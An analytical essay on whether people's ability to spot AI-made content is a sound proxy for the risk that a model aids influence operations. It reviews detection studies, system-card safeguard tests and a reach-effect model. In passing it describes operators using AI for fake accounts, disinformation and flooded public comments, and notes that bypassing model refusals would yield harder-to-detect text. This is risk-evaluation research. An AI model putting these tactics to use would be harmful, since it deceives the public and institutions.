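# Is Human Detectability a Valid Proxy for Influence-Operation Risk?

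## What influence operations are and what it means to detect AI content

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or political behaviour while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. Governments run them against foreign publics and sometimes their own citizens. Politicians also run them, as do marketing firms that sell the service. Much of the work happens online, through fake accounts, invented news sites and comments that seem to come from ordinary people.

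AI systems can write those comments, draw the faces on the fake accounts and produce the videos. A developer about to release a new model therefore has reason to ask what it would let an operator do that the operator could not do otherwise. Evaluators call this difference uplift. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs such tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an evaluation of how well the model can run an influence campaign by itself. The company says that outside testers' findings on its main risk areas inform its launch decisions.

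Important decisions about how to release a model depend on such tests. *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes how a developer can keep a model entirely closed, let people use it through an interface the developer controls, or publish it for anyone to download. The developer can also add guardrails that restrict what the model will write. Publication is the hardest option to reverse, because people can then run copies that nobody monitors.

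One simple way to inform that choice is to show people AI content (text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or altered) alongside genuine content, and count how often they can tell which is which. This measures human detectability, which is how well people can tell AI content from genuine content without the help of software. The model looks dangerous if nobody can tell the difference and fairly harmless if everybody can. Whether that reasoning is sound, especially the inference that a model is fairly harmless if people can detect its content, depends on what influence operations consist of and what exactly people have detected when they identify something as AI content.

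### What counts as an influence operation

Definitions of influence operations differ slightly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which grew out of work between Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, defines them as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience", regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses a similar definition that mentions political outcomes as well as opinions.

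Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, polices a narrower category called coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Its definition covers groups that work together to distort public debate for strategic ends and depend mainly on fake accounts to do so. If a company secretly paid real people to praise it under their own names, the campaign would meet the broader definition but might well fall outside Meta's.

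All these definitions require deception about the source or the purpose. A state broadcaster that openly attacks a foreign government under its own logo is therefore producing propaganda rather than running an influence operation. A network of invented citizens counts as an influence operation even if it repeats only accurate criticisms of that government.

An influence operation also doesn't have to change anyone's mind. Goldstein and colleagues list three aims of operators: to activate people who already hold a belief, to persuade people of a new one, and to distract. Distraction works by drawing the audience's attention away from an awkward story, and the content used to do this can be silly, obviously partisan, or disbelieved by most of the people who see it.

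### Actor, behaviour and content

Researchers usually analyse influence operations using the scheme in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019). The actor is whoever runs the campaign and conceals their role in it. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a campaign look bigger or more spontaneous than it is, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Content is the campaign's posts, pictures, articles and videos.

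An invented case makes the parts easier to see. A state-owned gas company wants voters in a neighbouring country to reject an undersea power cable in a referendum, and it hires a marketing firm to help. The firm opens 200 social media accounts in the names of local residents who do not exist, and a website called the Coastal Energy Forum. It programs the accounts to like and repost one another within minutes, so that a dozen employees pass for a groundswell. Among the things the accounts post are these:

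- a short text, written by a language model, which correctly reports that the national audit office found the cable project two years behind schedule;
- a message that an employee typed by hand, claiming falsely that the cable will cut off power to the regional hospital;
- an AI cartoon in which the energy minister, drawn as an octopus, strangles a fishing boat with the cable.

In this cable campaign, the actors are the gas company and the firm it hired. The behaviour is their use of false identities and programmed applause. The content is the three items and everything like them.

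A voter scrolling past sees only the content. François made the general point that every user can look at a post and form an opinion of it, but observers struggle to trace a message to a hidden actor or see a pattern across a whole campaign. The platform is much better placed to do both. It might notice, for example, that all 200 accounts log in from the same six phones, which a voter couldn't learn from reading the audit post, however carefully.

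Platforms and researchers look at all three parts because, as Goldstein and colleagues explain, any one of them can be authentic in an inauthentic campaign. Fake accounts can promote real journalism, and real activists can use automation to look more numerous than they are. Some operations give the audience almost nothing to inspect. In 2021 Twitter removed a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government whose operators had tried to get activists' posts taken down by filing false copyright complaints against their accounts.

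Others have tried to fill gaps in the scheme. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed distribution as a fourth part. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), in work on European Union policy, added degree and effect to ABC, making ABCDE. These additions cover whether the content reaches anyone and what effect it has.

A test of human detectability covers very little of this scheme, because it examines only one property (how something was made) of one part (the content). Starting with content is understandable, since generative models produce it and evaluators can show it to test subjects most easily. François complained in 2019 that regulators similarly exaggerated the role of content, probably because it was the part everyone could see. But language models may also affect the other parts, and Goldstein and colleagues organized their 2023 forecast of how the technology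 would change operations around all three.

### Three things a person might detect

Detecting AI content in an influence operation can mean recognising that an AI system made it, that its claim is false, or that somebody is organising the message from behind a false front. Recognising AI authorship takes evidence such as quirks of style or rendering, recognising a falsehood takes knowledge of the subject, and recognising that there is a hidden organiser usually takes account data that only a platform holds.

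Other researchers have drawn parts of this distinction. Goldstein and Lohn treat finding an influence operation and recognising AI-written text as separate challenges for an investigator, who may manage one without the other. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) separates labels that describe how media was made from labels that warn that it may mislead. The first kind applies to a great deal of material that misleads nobody.

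AI authorship does not by itself make a text false or hide who is behind it. A town council might use a language model to translate an accurate flood warning and publish it under the council's own name. The audit post in the cable campaign is also true and machine-written, but a reader who correctly identified its style as AI-written would learn nothing about the gas company. If the reader then concluded that the cable was on schedule after all, the detection would have misled them.

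Neither false claims nor influence operations require AI. A candidate who misstates a crime figure at a rally, speaking under their own name, makes a false claim without AI or a hidden sponsor. François recounts an influence operation carried out by hand. On 11 September 2014, a set of apparently unconnected Twitter accounts spread false reports of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The campaign included videos, a dedicated website and alarming messages to officials and the media. Investigators later traced the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" that paid people to post under false identities. Because people produced the content, a test of whether readers could recognise AI content would not have detected the operation.

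A hidden organiser can also use material that is true and human-made. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that the company attributes to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, working with a Russian public relations firm. In the United States, the network promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president. The people promoting the articles misrepresented who they were, and Meta bases its enforcement on that kind of deception, whatever the network posts.

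Anyone can recognise some content as AI-made even though its sponsor stays hidden. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, videos in the style of Lego films mocked the American side. McNeil (2026) reported on these videos in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*. In one animation from a pro-Iran studio, which no viewer would mistake for news footage, an Iranian man grills four American aircraft over a campfire like a kebab.

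*Explosive Media*, a 2026 report by the Canadian government's Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM Canada), links a Tehran outlet of the same name, which produces Lego-style videos, to the Iranian state. It judges that the link likely runs through Saeed Jalili, who represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's national security council. The outlet denies any tie to the state and asks its audience for donations in cryptocurrency. The concealment is limited, since any viewer can see which side the videos are on, but viewers can't tell from the Lego-style figures whether the state is behind them.

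Real operations mix these combinations. The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in August 2026 used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a front organisation, the International Burke Institute. The institute's website carried research copied from elsewhere, some of it under the wrong names. One article by the Migration Policy Institute was credited to an Australian professor of food chemistry. So the posts were AI-written, the article was real and human-written, its byline was false, and the organisers were hidden. Detecting that the posts were AI-written would have exposed only one of several deceptions, and arguably the least important.

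AI authorship and falsehood are closely linked when content purports to record a real event. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people worry about AI images mainly because an image can seem to prove that an event took place. If an AI system generated a video that purports to show a politician taking a bribe, the recording is fake and the accusation loses that evidence, though the politician might still have taken the bribe. Deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that appear to show a real person or event, therefore make human detectability look like a better guide to risk than it may be for other material. Most text does not work as evidence in this way. For example, whether a sentence about an audit is true depends on the audit, not on whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

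### A proxy and the two inferences drawn from it

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure. Doctors, for example, take a patient's temperature because they cannot see an infection directly. A proxy can be informative when it gives one result and a poor guide when it gives the opposite result. A fever is useful evidence of infection, but a normal temperature is weaker evidence of health, because a frail patient can have a serious infection without a fever.

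Researchers who study influence operations rely on many proxies. They often count clicks and shares, for example, which Goldstein and colleagues consider an inadequate stand-in for social influence. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, lawmakers writing rules on AI labels often regulate content by the technical method used to manipulate it, as a proxy for what the manipulation means. They do this partly to avoid giving a few social media companies more control over judgements about content. That motive is sensible, and a proxy can be both convenient and valid, but its validity depends on how closely it tracks what it stands in for.

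With human detectability, the important quantity is the added harm to expect from influence operations that use the model. People draw two inferences about it:

- **The warning:** people cannot spot it, so the risk is high.
- **The reassurance:** people can spot it, so the risk is low.

The warning is that the risk is high if people can't detect the content, and the reassurance is that the risk is not high if they can. Neither claim implies the other. Even if the warning were always true, detectable content could still be dangerous in some way that doesn't depend on fooling anyone about who or what made it, which would make the reassurance false. The reassurance could also be true while the warning is false. Every model whose output people can spot might be harmless, but so might many models whose output they can't spot, because the operators have no audience.

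Few evaluators would defend either inference as a strict rule. It is fairer to read them as a statistical claim that, other things being equal, a model is less useful to operators if people spot its output more often. That could be true for some kinds of operation and false for others.

The two mistakes also have different consequences. A developer who wrongly heeds the warning restricts a model that would have added little to any influence campaign, at some loss to legitimate users. A developer who wrongly accepts the reassurance releases a model without the safeguards it needed, and if the model is downloadable, the developer cannot recall it. The reassurance therefore needs stronger evidence than the warning.

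Part of its appeal may come from the ambiguity of the word "detect". Goldstein and colleagues list detectability among the things that limit what an operation can achieve, since platforms and independent researchers look for operations and platforms remove the ones that are found. But they mean detecting the operation, which in the cable campaign would require somebody to notice the six phones. A voter who recognises the octopus as AI-made has not noticed the phones, and the 200 accounts stay up.

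## How human detection has been used to judge misuse risk

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. It had built the model in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the bigger ones generally wrote better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger models to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest model first and the other three over the next nine months, looking for signs of danger between releases. Part of that search was showing people GPT-2's writing and asking what they thought of it.

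### Credibility scores and the release of GPT-2

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran these studies. They began with news articles that GPT-2 wrote and a person then selected, to imitate a propagandist who discards weak articles. When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August 2019, it reported that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The company said that this and similar work on another model made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

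Kreps and McCain then repeated the experiment without hand-picking the stories. They took 300 stories from each of the three largest models, all continuing the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The difference between the two larger models was small enough to be due to chance in who read which story.

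Kreps and McCain inferred that the largest model did not have "a significantly higher capability for misuse" than the next largest. OpenAI published that model in November and said that the small increase in credibility had made it "more inclined to release". Its other reasons included that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that determined people could build a copy anyway.

This is an unusual kind of reassurance, because OpenAI thought readers found GPT-2 convincing. It argued that the 774-million-parameter model was already public, so an operator would gain little by upgrading to one that readers found barely more credible. That is a sensible way to think about uplift if credibility is the main thing the operator would gain.

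The numbers were weak evidence for this, though. Kreps and McCain expected the gap between the two largest models to become statistically significant if they surveyed more people. The largest model also received more top scores, with 19 of its 200 readers giving it full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the second-largest model. An operator who can generate hundreds of stories and publish the best few should care more about top scores than the average.

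Later figures show increasing rather than diminishing returns to model size. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites a later paper by Kreps and co-authors that gives the three models credibility scores of 6.65, 6.72 and 6.93, from smallest to largest. The second increase in size added three times as much credibility as the first.

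A more basic problem with treating these scores as evidence about detection is that nobody asked the readers who or what had written the stories. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and some others suspected "fake news". But none of the readers who explained their ratings said they thought the author wasn't human. So they could reject a story without recognising that a machine wrote it.

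Solaiman and colleagues nevertheless discuss the results under the heading "Human Detection". They also describe readers who noticed errors or missing sources and then explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. That is useful to know about propaganda, but it concerns belief in a claim. (Whether such articles change political attitudes is a further question, which Kreps and McCain took up with Miles Brundage.)

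### Asking people who made it

OpenAI ran a proper detection test on its next big model, GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had models of different sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. For each model, around 80 Americans read a mix of its articles and the human-written originals. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

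The researchers left out the "don't knows" and counted how often the rest were right. Guessing would give 50%. Readers scored 86% on a deliberately bad model, 76% on the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% on the full-sized one. They also scored 52% on the full-sized model when the articles were longer, at around 500 words.

Brown and colleagues ran this test mainly to measure quality. Developers train language models to imitate human text, so if readers can't tell the imitation from the original, the training has worked. But in the paper's discussion of misuse, they also called the result "a concerning milestone". They reasoned that spam, phishing and misinformation often depend on having enough people to write decent text, and that a model that can write it removes that limit.

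The same part of the paper has evidence that points the other way. The researchers watched forums where people discuss misinformation tactics and fraud, and found no successful uses of language models. They also consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the relevant operations since GPT-2 came out. The analysts doubted that the models were worth serious investment, because they were hard to steer and nobody had shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text.

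That assessment is now badly out of date, since operators do use language models, but it still shows why a detection score can't replace a full risk assessment. Brown and colleagues treated risk as a combination of how likely a misuse is and how much damage it would do. Readers' guesses about 25 news articles are some evidence of what the text could do if somebody used it, but almost none of whether anybody will.

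Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, brought the test much closer to an actual influence operation. They planned an election disinformation campaign in four stages: a news article, profiles for fake social media accounts, posts reacting to the article, and replies agreeing with the posts. Thirteen language models and a team of people wrote material for each stage. The stories claimed either that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds or that the date of a local election had changed.

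They then recruited 2,340 people across three experiments. Each participant saw the work of just one model, mixed in equal numbers with the human-written material, and labelled every item as human or AI. The researchers called the outcome "humanness":

humanness = AI items labelled human ÷ all AI items labelled

Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. Meta's Llama 3 scored highest, at 62%, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 59%. On average, participants labelled these two models' items as human more often than they did items written by people.

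Williams and colleagues concluded that people couldn't discern a model's content when participants called more than 50% of its posts human, but that doesn't follow. If participants called 60% of a model's posts human but 80% of the real human posts, the model would score above 50% even though people could still partly tell the difference. The conclusion is much better supported for Llama 3 and Gemini, because participants in the same test called their posts human more often than the posts people wrote.

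A low score is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect a model's refusals as well as the quality of its writing. Llama 2 and Gemma sometimes refused to write the disinformation, and participants easily recognised the refusals as AI-written. Without the refusals, both models would have scored among the highest, so an operator who got round the safeguard would have had text that was much harder to spot.

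The study also conflates two things a person might detect. Williams and colleagues say a successful operation needs realistic content, meaning that readers don't realise that somebody made it to push a narrative or that one actor is coordinating it. But they asked participants only whether a human or an AI wrote each item.

They conclude overall that language models can produce high-quality material for such operations at far lower cost. This conclusion rests on how often readers labelled the articles as human and on a separate estimate of prices. A commercial writing service charges about $15 per article, so ten articles a day would cost around $4,500 a month. They estimated that Gemini could write the same amount for 30 cents. The saving would be the same whether readers labelled 62% or 40% of the articles as human, although the articles might be worth less to an operator at 40%.

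### The same test for images

Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues (2025) did something similar with pictures in *OPENFAKE*. While building a large collection of real and AI images to train automatic detectors, they tested how well people could spot the newer fakes. They showed 100 people 24 images each, made up of 12 real photographs and two fakes from each of six image generators. They generated every fake from a description of a real photograph, so that the subject matter wouldn't give it away.

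Participants spotted 88% of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (an open model from 2022), 68% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1, and only 49% of those from Google's Imagen 3. They correctly recognised 72% of the real photographs. Each generator's figure is based on about 200 judgements, enough to separate the best from the worst but not to rank the ones in the middle with much confidence.

Livernoche and colleagues describe the survey as a way to assess the "deception risk" of current generators. The term fits if it means only the risk that a viewer mistakes a fake for a photograph. They also identified 163 deepfakes among roughly 2,000 images posted on social media around the 2025 Canadian federal election, and some of the deepfakes were obviously artificial. Citing earlier research, they say that even these reinforced existing biases more effectively than misleading text alone. This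 isn't strong evidence, because they didn't measure the effect themselves. Still, the paper includes a reason to think that a fake can do harm even when viewers detect it, as well as a test of whether they can.

### What developers say about newer models

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes its risks and how they tested for them. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that without safeguards, the model's "heightened realism" could lead to more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. It repeated the warning almost word for word in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* later that year.

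Neither card reports a test of whether people could tell the images from photographs. OpenAI tested its safeguards instead. For the standard mode of Images 2.0, it generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged that 685 of the images broke them, and the safeguards caught 658 of those. This test measures how often a forbidden image gets through, but not whether the 27 that did would have fooled anyone.

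OpenAI had similar worries about *Sora 2*, a video model from September 2025, because of its "hyperrealistic video and audio". According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, the company at first gave access by invitation and restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people.

In earlier speech research, Chen, Liu and colleagues made a stronger claim of realism, announcing in *VALL-E 2* that their voice model had achieved "human parity". Microsoft says this conclusion was based solely on experiments on two speech datasets. It had no plans to release the model to the public, and it listed impersonation and the spoofing of voice identification among the possible misuses. Spoofing voice identification doesn't depend on human listeners, since the voice only has to fool a machine.

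People outside the companies also link realism to danger. For *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims that had recently spread online. It produced an image for every one, including a fake Russian passport for the Ukrainian president. They concluded that malign actors could now spread false claims with images "far more realistic and persuasive" than the ones those actors typically use. The audit is good evidence that the model refused none of the requests, but the claim about realism and persuasiveness rests on Chomnalez and Rubinson's own impression, because they didn't test either on anybody.

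Almost all of these statements are versions of the warning. None of these papers and cards states outright that a model is safe because people can spot its output, though OpenAI's reasoning about the last GPT-2 model comes closest. The reassurance is mostly implicit. If greater realism makes a new model more dangerous, it is natural to suppose that a less realistic model is less dangerous. Williams and colleagues come close to saying so. One reason they give for why it was unclear how well AI-driven operations would work is that people "may still be able to spot AI generated content", which seems to assume that being spotted would make an operation less effective.

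### The case for using detectability

There are decent reasons to run these tests. They need few resources. Brown and colleagues used 25 headlines and about 80 readers per model, and Livernoche and colleagues needed only a survey of 100 people. A developer can run such a test before release, without showing propaganda to anyone who hasn't agreed to see it. Some developers now test whether a model can run a whole campaign, but that takes much more work.

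Detection tests are also easy to score, because the evaluator knows whether a person or an AI made each item and can mark every answer right or wrong. Evaluators have no such answer key for how much a campaign damaged public debate.

Different teams can also repeat the test and get similar results. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) describes a separate experiment in which people identified the author of GPT-2 text 57.9% of the time and of GPT-3 text 49.9% of the time. The GPT-3 figure is close to the 52% that Brown and colleagues had found the year before. Because the task stays the same, evaluators can also compare models across years. Williams and colleagues tested models released between 2019 and 2024, and the newer ones generally passed as human more often, with a correlation of −0.82 between a model's age and its humanness.

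The best argument for the reassurance, however, is that some harms do need a convincing fake. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which AI images passed as records of events, such as a false picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023 and scenes of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport. A hoax like the Pentagon one loses most of its force if nearly everyone can see at a glance that the picture is fabricated. A generator whose pictures look wrong to everybody therefore offers little uplift to an operator who wants to fake a bombing, and the reassurance has some merit in such cases.

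Even then, a survey is only a rough guide to misuse risk. Wu and colleagues argue that the harm from a fake image depends on what it is meant to make people do, how much authority they give the sender, how fast it spreads and what they check before acting. Their example is a fabricated payment screenshot, which causes a loss when an accounting team accepts it without looking up the transaction. The same team might have spotted the fake in a survey if they had been told beforehand that half the screenshots were false.

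Wu and colleagues also point out that some generators can keep a person or place consistent across several pictures. An operator could use this to make a set of fakes that seem to confirm one another. A test that shows each image separately, like the one Livernoche and colleagues ran, would not measure that advantage.

Detection tests are also becoming less able to distinguish between models, at least for text. Once readers are only guessing, a better model can hardly lower their accuracy further, unless they start to judge its text to be human more often than text people wrote. Readers had reached that point with short news articles by 2020. A new model might be far better than GPT-3 at translating propaganda or managing fake accounts and still get about the same result on Brown and colleagues' test, so an evaluator who relied on that test would rate the two models as equally risky.

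## What must be true for detection to predict harm

The reassurance (people can spot it, so the risk is low) skips several steps between a viewer recognising a piece of content and an operation doing less harm. A short formula makes those steps explicit. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that a viewer recognises the content as AI-made.
- E_u is the average effect on a viewer who doesn't recognise it.
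- E_r is the average effect on a viewer who does.
- R is reach, the number of real people in the intended audience who see it.

An effect here means a shift in opinion towards the operator's view, in points on a 100-point scale. If p is 0.3, then 30% of viewers shift by E_r on average and the other 70% by E_u. So:

effect per exposure = (1 − p)E_u + pE_r

total effect = R × [(1 − p)E_u + pE_r]

A detection test estimates only p.

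Political scientists have long treated persuasion as two steps, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to chatbots. Once people were talking to the chatbots, their opinions changed about as much as they did with campaign adverts. But when the researchers ran an advert on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat, 8,253 people saw it and only 73 typed two or more messages to the bot. A laboratory study that starts with the conversation doesn't measure the earlier step, where nearly everyone was lost.

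### When p puts systems in the right order

The effect per exposure can also be written as E_u − p(E_u − E_r). A higher p therefore reduces the effect only if E_r is smaller than E_u, and the gap between them determines by how much. An evaluator who wants to rank systems by risk using p alone needs three things to be true:

1. Recognising the content removes most of its effect, so E_r is near zero or negative.
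2. The p that people achieve in the laboratory holds in ordinary use.
3. Reach and E_u don't vary so much between systems that they swamp the differences in p.

If everything else were equal, any gap between E_u and E_r would give the right ranking. Everything else is rarely equal, so the size of the gap matters. If E_r is zero, content that 10% of viewers recognise has nine times the effect of content that 90% recognise. If E_r is half of E_u, content keeps half its effect even when every viewer recognises it. If E_r is negative, recognised content backfires. With E_u at 2 points and E_r at −1, the net effect is negative once more than two thirds of viewers recognise the content.

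There is some evidence for a large gap and some for none. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found that visible flaws can make a deepfake video less credible. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it admitted to being an AI or posed as a human. The gap is probably larger for content that serves as evidence, such as a deepfake of a bribe, than for text like the audit post in the cable campaign.

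The laboratory value of p matters because small changes in it can change the effect a lot. Suppose that E_u is 2, E_r is 0 and 90% of test subjects recognise a fake, which gives an effect of 0.2 points per exposure. If only 30% of people scrolling through a feed notice, the effect is 1.4 points, seven times as large. A ranking of models could still be valid if the models stay in the same order. The claim that "the risk is low" is less secure, because it depends on the size of the effect.

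Two hypothetical operations illustrate the effect of reach. The first spreads crude videos to 2,000,000 people, 90% of whom recognise them as AI-made. The second spreads polished videos to 10,000 people, only 10% of whom recognise them as AI-made. In both operations, E_u is 2 points and E_r is 1 point.

| Invented operation | p | Effect per exposure | Reach | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude videos | 0.9 | (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.1 points | 2,000,000 | 2,200,000 |
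| Polished videos | 0.1 | (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 1) = 1.9 points | 10,000 | 19,000 |

The total is in points multiplied by people, so 2,200,000 is equivalent to moving 2.2 million people by one point each. A detection test would rank the polished videos as more dangerous, but the crude ones have more than 100 times the total effect.

The crude videos would still be far ahead if recognised videos had no effect, instead of keeping half of it as in the example. With E_r at zero, the totals would be 400,000 for the crude videos and 18,000 for the others. E_r does change how much extra reach it takes to reverse the ranking. With E_r at 1, the crude operation has the larger total effect once its audience is about 1.7 times as large as the other one's. It needs an audience more than nine times as large if E_r is zero.

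Adding up points this way treats all viewers alike. If the 10,000 people who saw the polished videos were the undecided voters in a close election, 19,000 points among them might matter more than 2.2 million spread over a country.

Posts about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook showed a pattern similar to the invented example. Allen, Watts and Rand tested how headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. According to the University of Pennsylvania, they used the results to predict the persuasive power of 13,206 widely viewed links, then combined each prediction with the number of people who saw the link. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but far more people saw sceptical posts that nobody had flagged. One of these, a Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died after a vaccination, was viewed by more than 50 million users. *Study*, a CIDRAP news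 report from the University of Minnesota, gives the total effect as 2.28 percentage points per user for the unflagged posts and 0.05 for the flagged ones. These are estimates of what people intended to do, extrapolated from surveys, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 40 for reach to lose its importance.

Detection tests are reasonable for a narrow comparison between models when reach depends only on the operator. If an operator switches image generators but keeps the same accounts and followers, R stays fixed and p might well show which generator is worse. The comparison fails if the model itself increases reach, for example by translating posts into ten languages or running more accounts. Reach can also depend on p. Platforms might remove fakes that users recognise and report, which would support the reassurance, but users might also share an obvious fake because it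 is funny, as with the Lego-style videos.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. A cancer trial may need many years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer, so researchers often measure something that happens sooner, such as whether the tumour shrinks. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict test for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required a surrogate to reflect everything that the treatment does to the outcome. Once you know how a patient's tumour responded, learning which drug the patient took should tell you nothing more about their risk of death. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, a simplified version of the two requirements is:

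P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), and P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

For AI, the treatment is the model, the surrogate is detectability and the outcome is harm. The criterion requires two models to be equally dangerous if people spot their output equally often. That is false if one is cheaper or can manage 200 fake accounts without help. Prentice's equivalent example is a cancer drug with life-threatening side effects, which affect patients' survival independently of the tumour.

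We can safely infer "no change in the outcome" from "no change in the surrogate" only if Prentice's criterion holds. An evaluator makes this inference when they conclude that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one because people spot its output just as easily. OpenAI's argument for publishing the largest GPT-2 model had the same form, with credibility as the surrogate.

Prentice also argued that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Detectability could likewise help compare two image generators as tools for faking a bombing without helping compare two language models as tools for running a troll farm.

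Few real measures would meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it probably unrealistic, so it would be unfair to dismiss detectability only because it falls short. Statisticians now often use a more practical test, which is whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most across many trials also improve the outcome most.

A surrogate can predict how a patient will do without predicting which treatment will work better. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who took drugs before surgery. Some had a "pathological complete response", meaning that no invasive cancer remained in the tissue surgeons removed. These patients had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the treatments' effects on the response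 rate explained only about 3% of the variation in their effects on those events, with a margin of error that ran up to 25%.

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations, all of which have counterparts in influence operations. A drug can affect survival directly, such as through toxicity, just as a model can help an operator directly by making text cheaper. Patients with milder disease also tend to respond well and live longer, whichever drug they take. Similarly, people who already reject a fake's message may be quicker to spot it, and it wouldn't have persuaded them anyway. Teaching everyone else to spot it might then achieve less than a comparison of people who spot it with people who don't suggests. Finally, doctors who see a poor response may switch to a more aggressive treatment, which evens out survival later. Operators who notice that their deepfakes look wrong can likewise switch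 to cartoons, which don't need to look real.

Improving a surrogate can make the outcome worse. Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death, so suppressing those beats seemed likely to save lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives results from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested this in patients in whom drugs had suppressed the irregular beats. Of the 730 who took encainide or flecainide, 7.7% died, compared with 3.0% of the 725 who took a placebo.

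Detectability could conceivably also mislead if exposure helps the operator. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because news of manipulation can cause as much confusion as a successful deception. E_r would then be at least as large as E_u, and an easily spotted fake might suit the operator better. They don't show how often this happens, so it would be a mistake to assume it is typical.

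A surrogate can predict the outcome it stands in for. Buyse and colleagues also report on eight drug trials in another group of breast cancer patients, where the effect on survival without disease explained about 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival. But researchers needed both measures for 21,480 patients to establish this, and such results can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the corresponding figure was 98% when doctors had few drugs to try after the first one failed, and 46% in a later analysis, when they had more. Checking detectability this way would require a detection score and a measured effect for each of many models or campaigns. Williams and colleagues had detection scores for 13 models, but didn't measure how any of the text affected readers' opinions.

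### Harms that need no belief in a fake

In the exposure formula, harm occurs when a person sees content and changes their mind. But several kinds of harm don't require anyone to believe a fake, and some don't require a human viewer.

People often take agreement as a sign that something is true, and an operator can manufacture apparent consensus with likes, which have no style or rendering to inspect. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed statements in a group chat with three AI agents, which were apparently not presented as human. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start. The effect was weaker on questions of value, and agents that sounded scripted made some people more resistant. Three opponents also supply more counterarguments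 than one, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from the agreement itself, but people evidently can move towards the opinion of a group of machines.

Flooding works on institutions that count messages. A Californian air-quality board voted 7–5 against new clean-air rules after a flood of opposing emails, which carried some weight with the agency, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the advocacy firm behind the campaign sells AI tools, but its founder denies using them in this case. Nobody has shown that the emails decided the vote. The board mainly needed to know whether the named residents had sent them, and it couldn't have learned that even by recognising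 AI writing perfectly.

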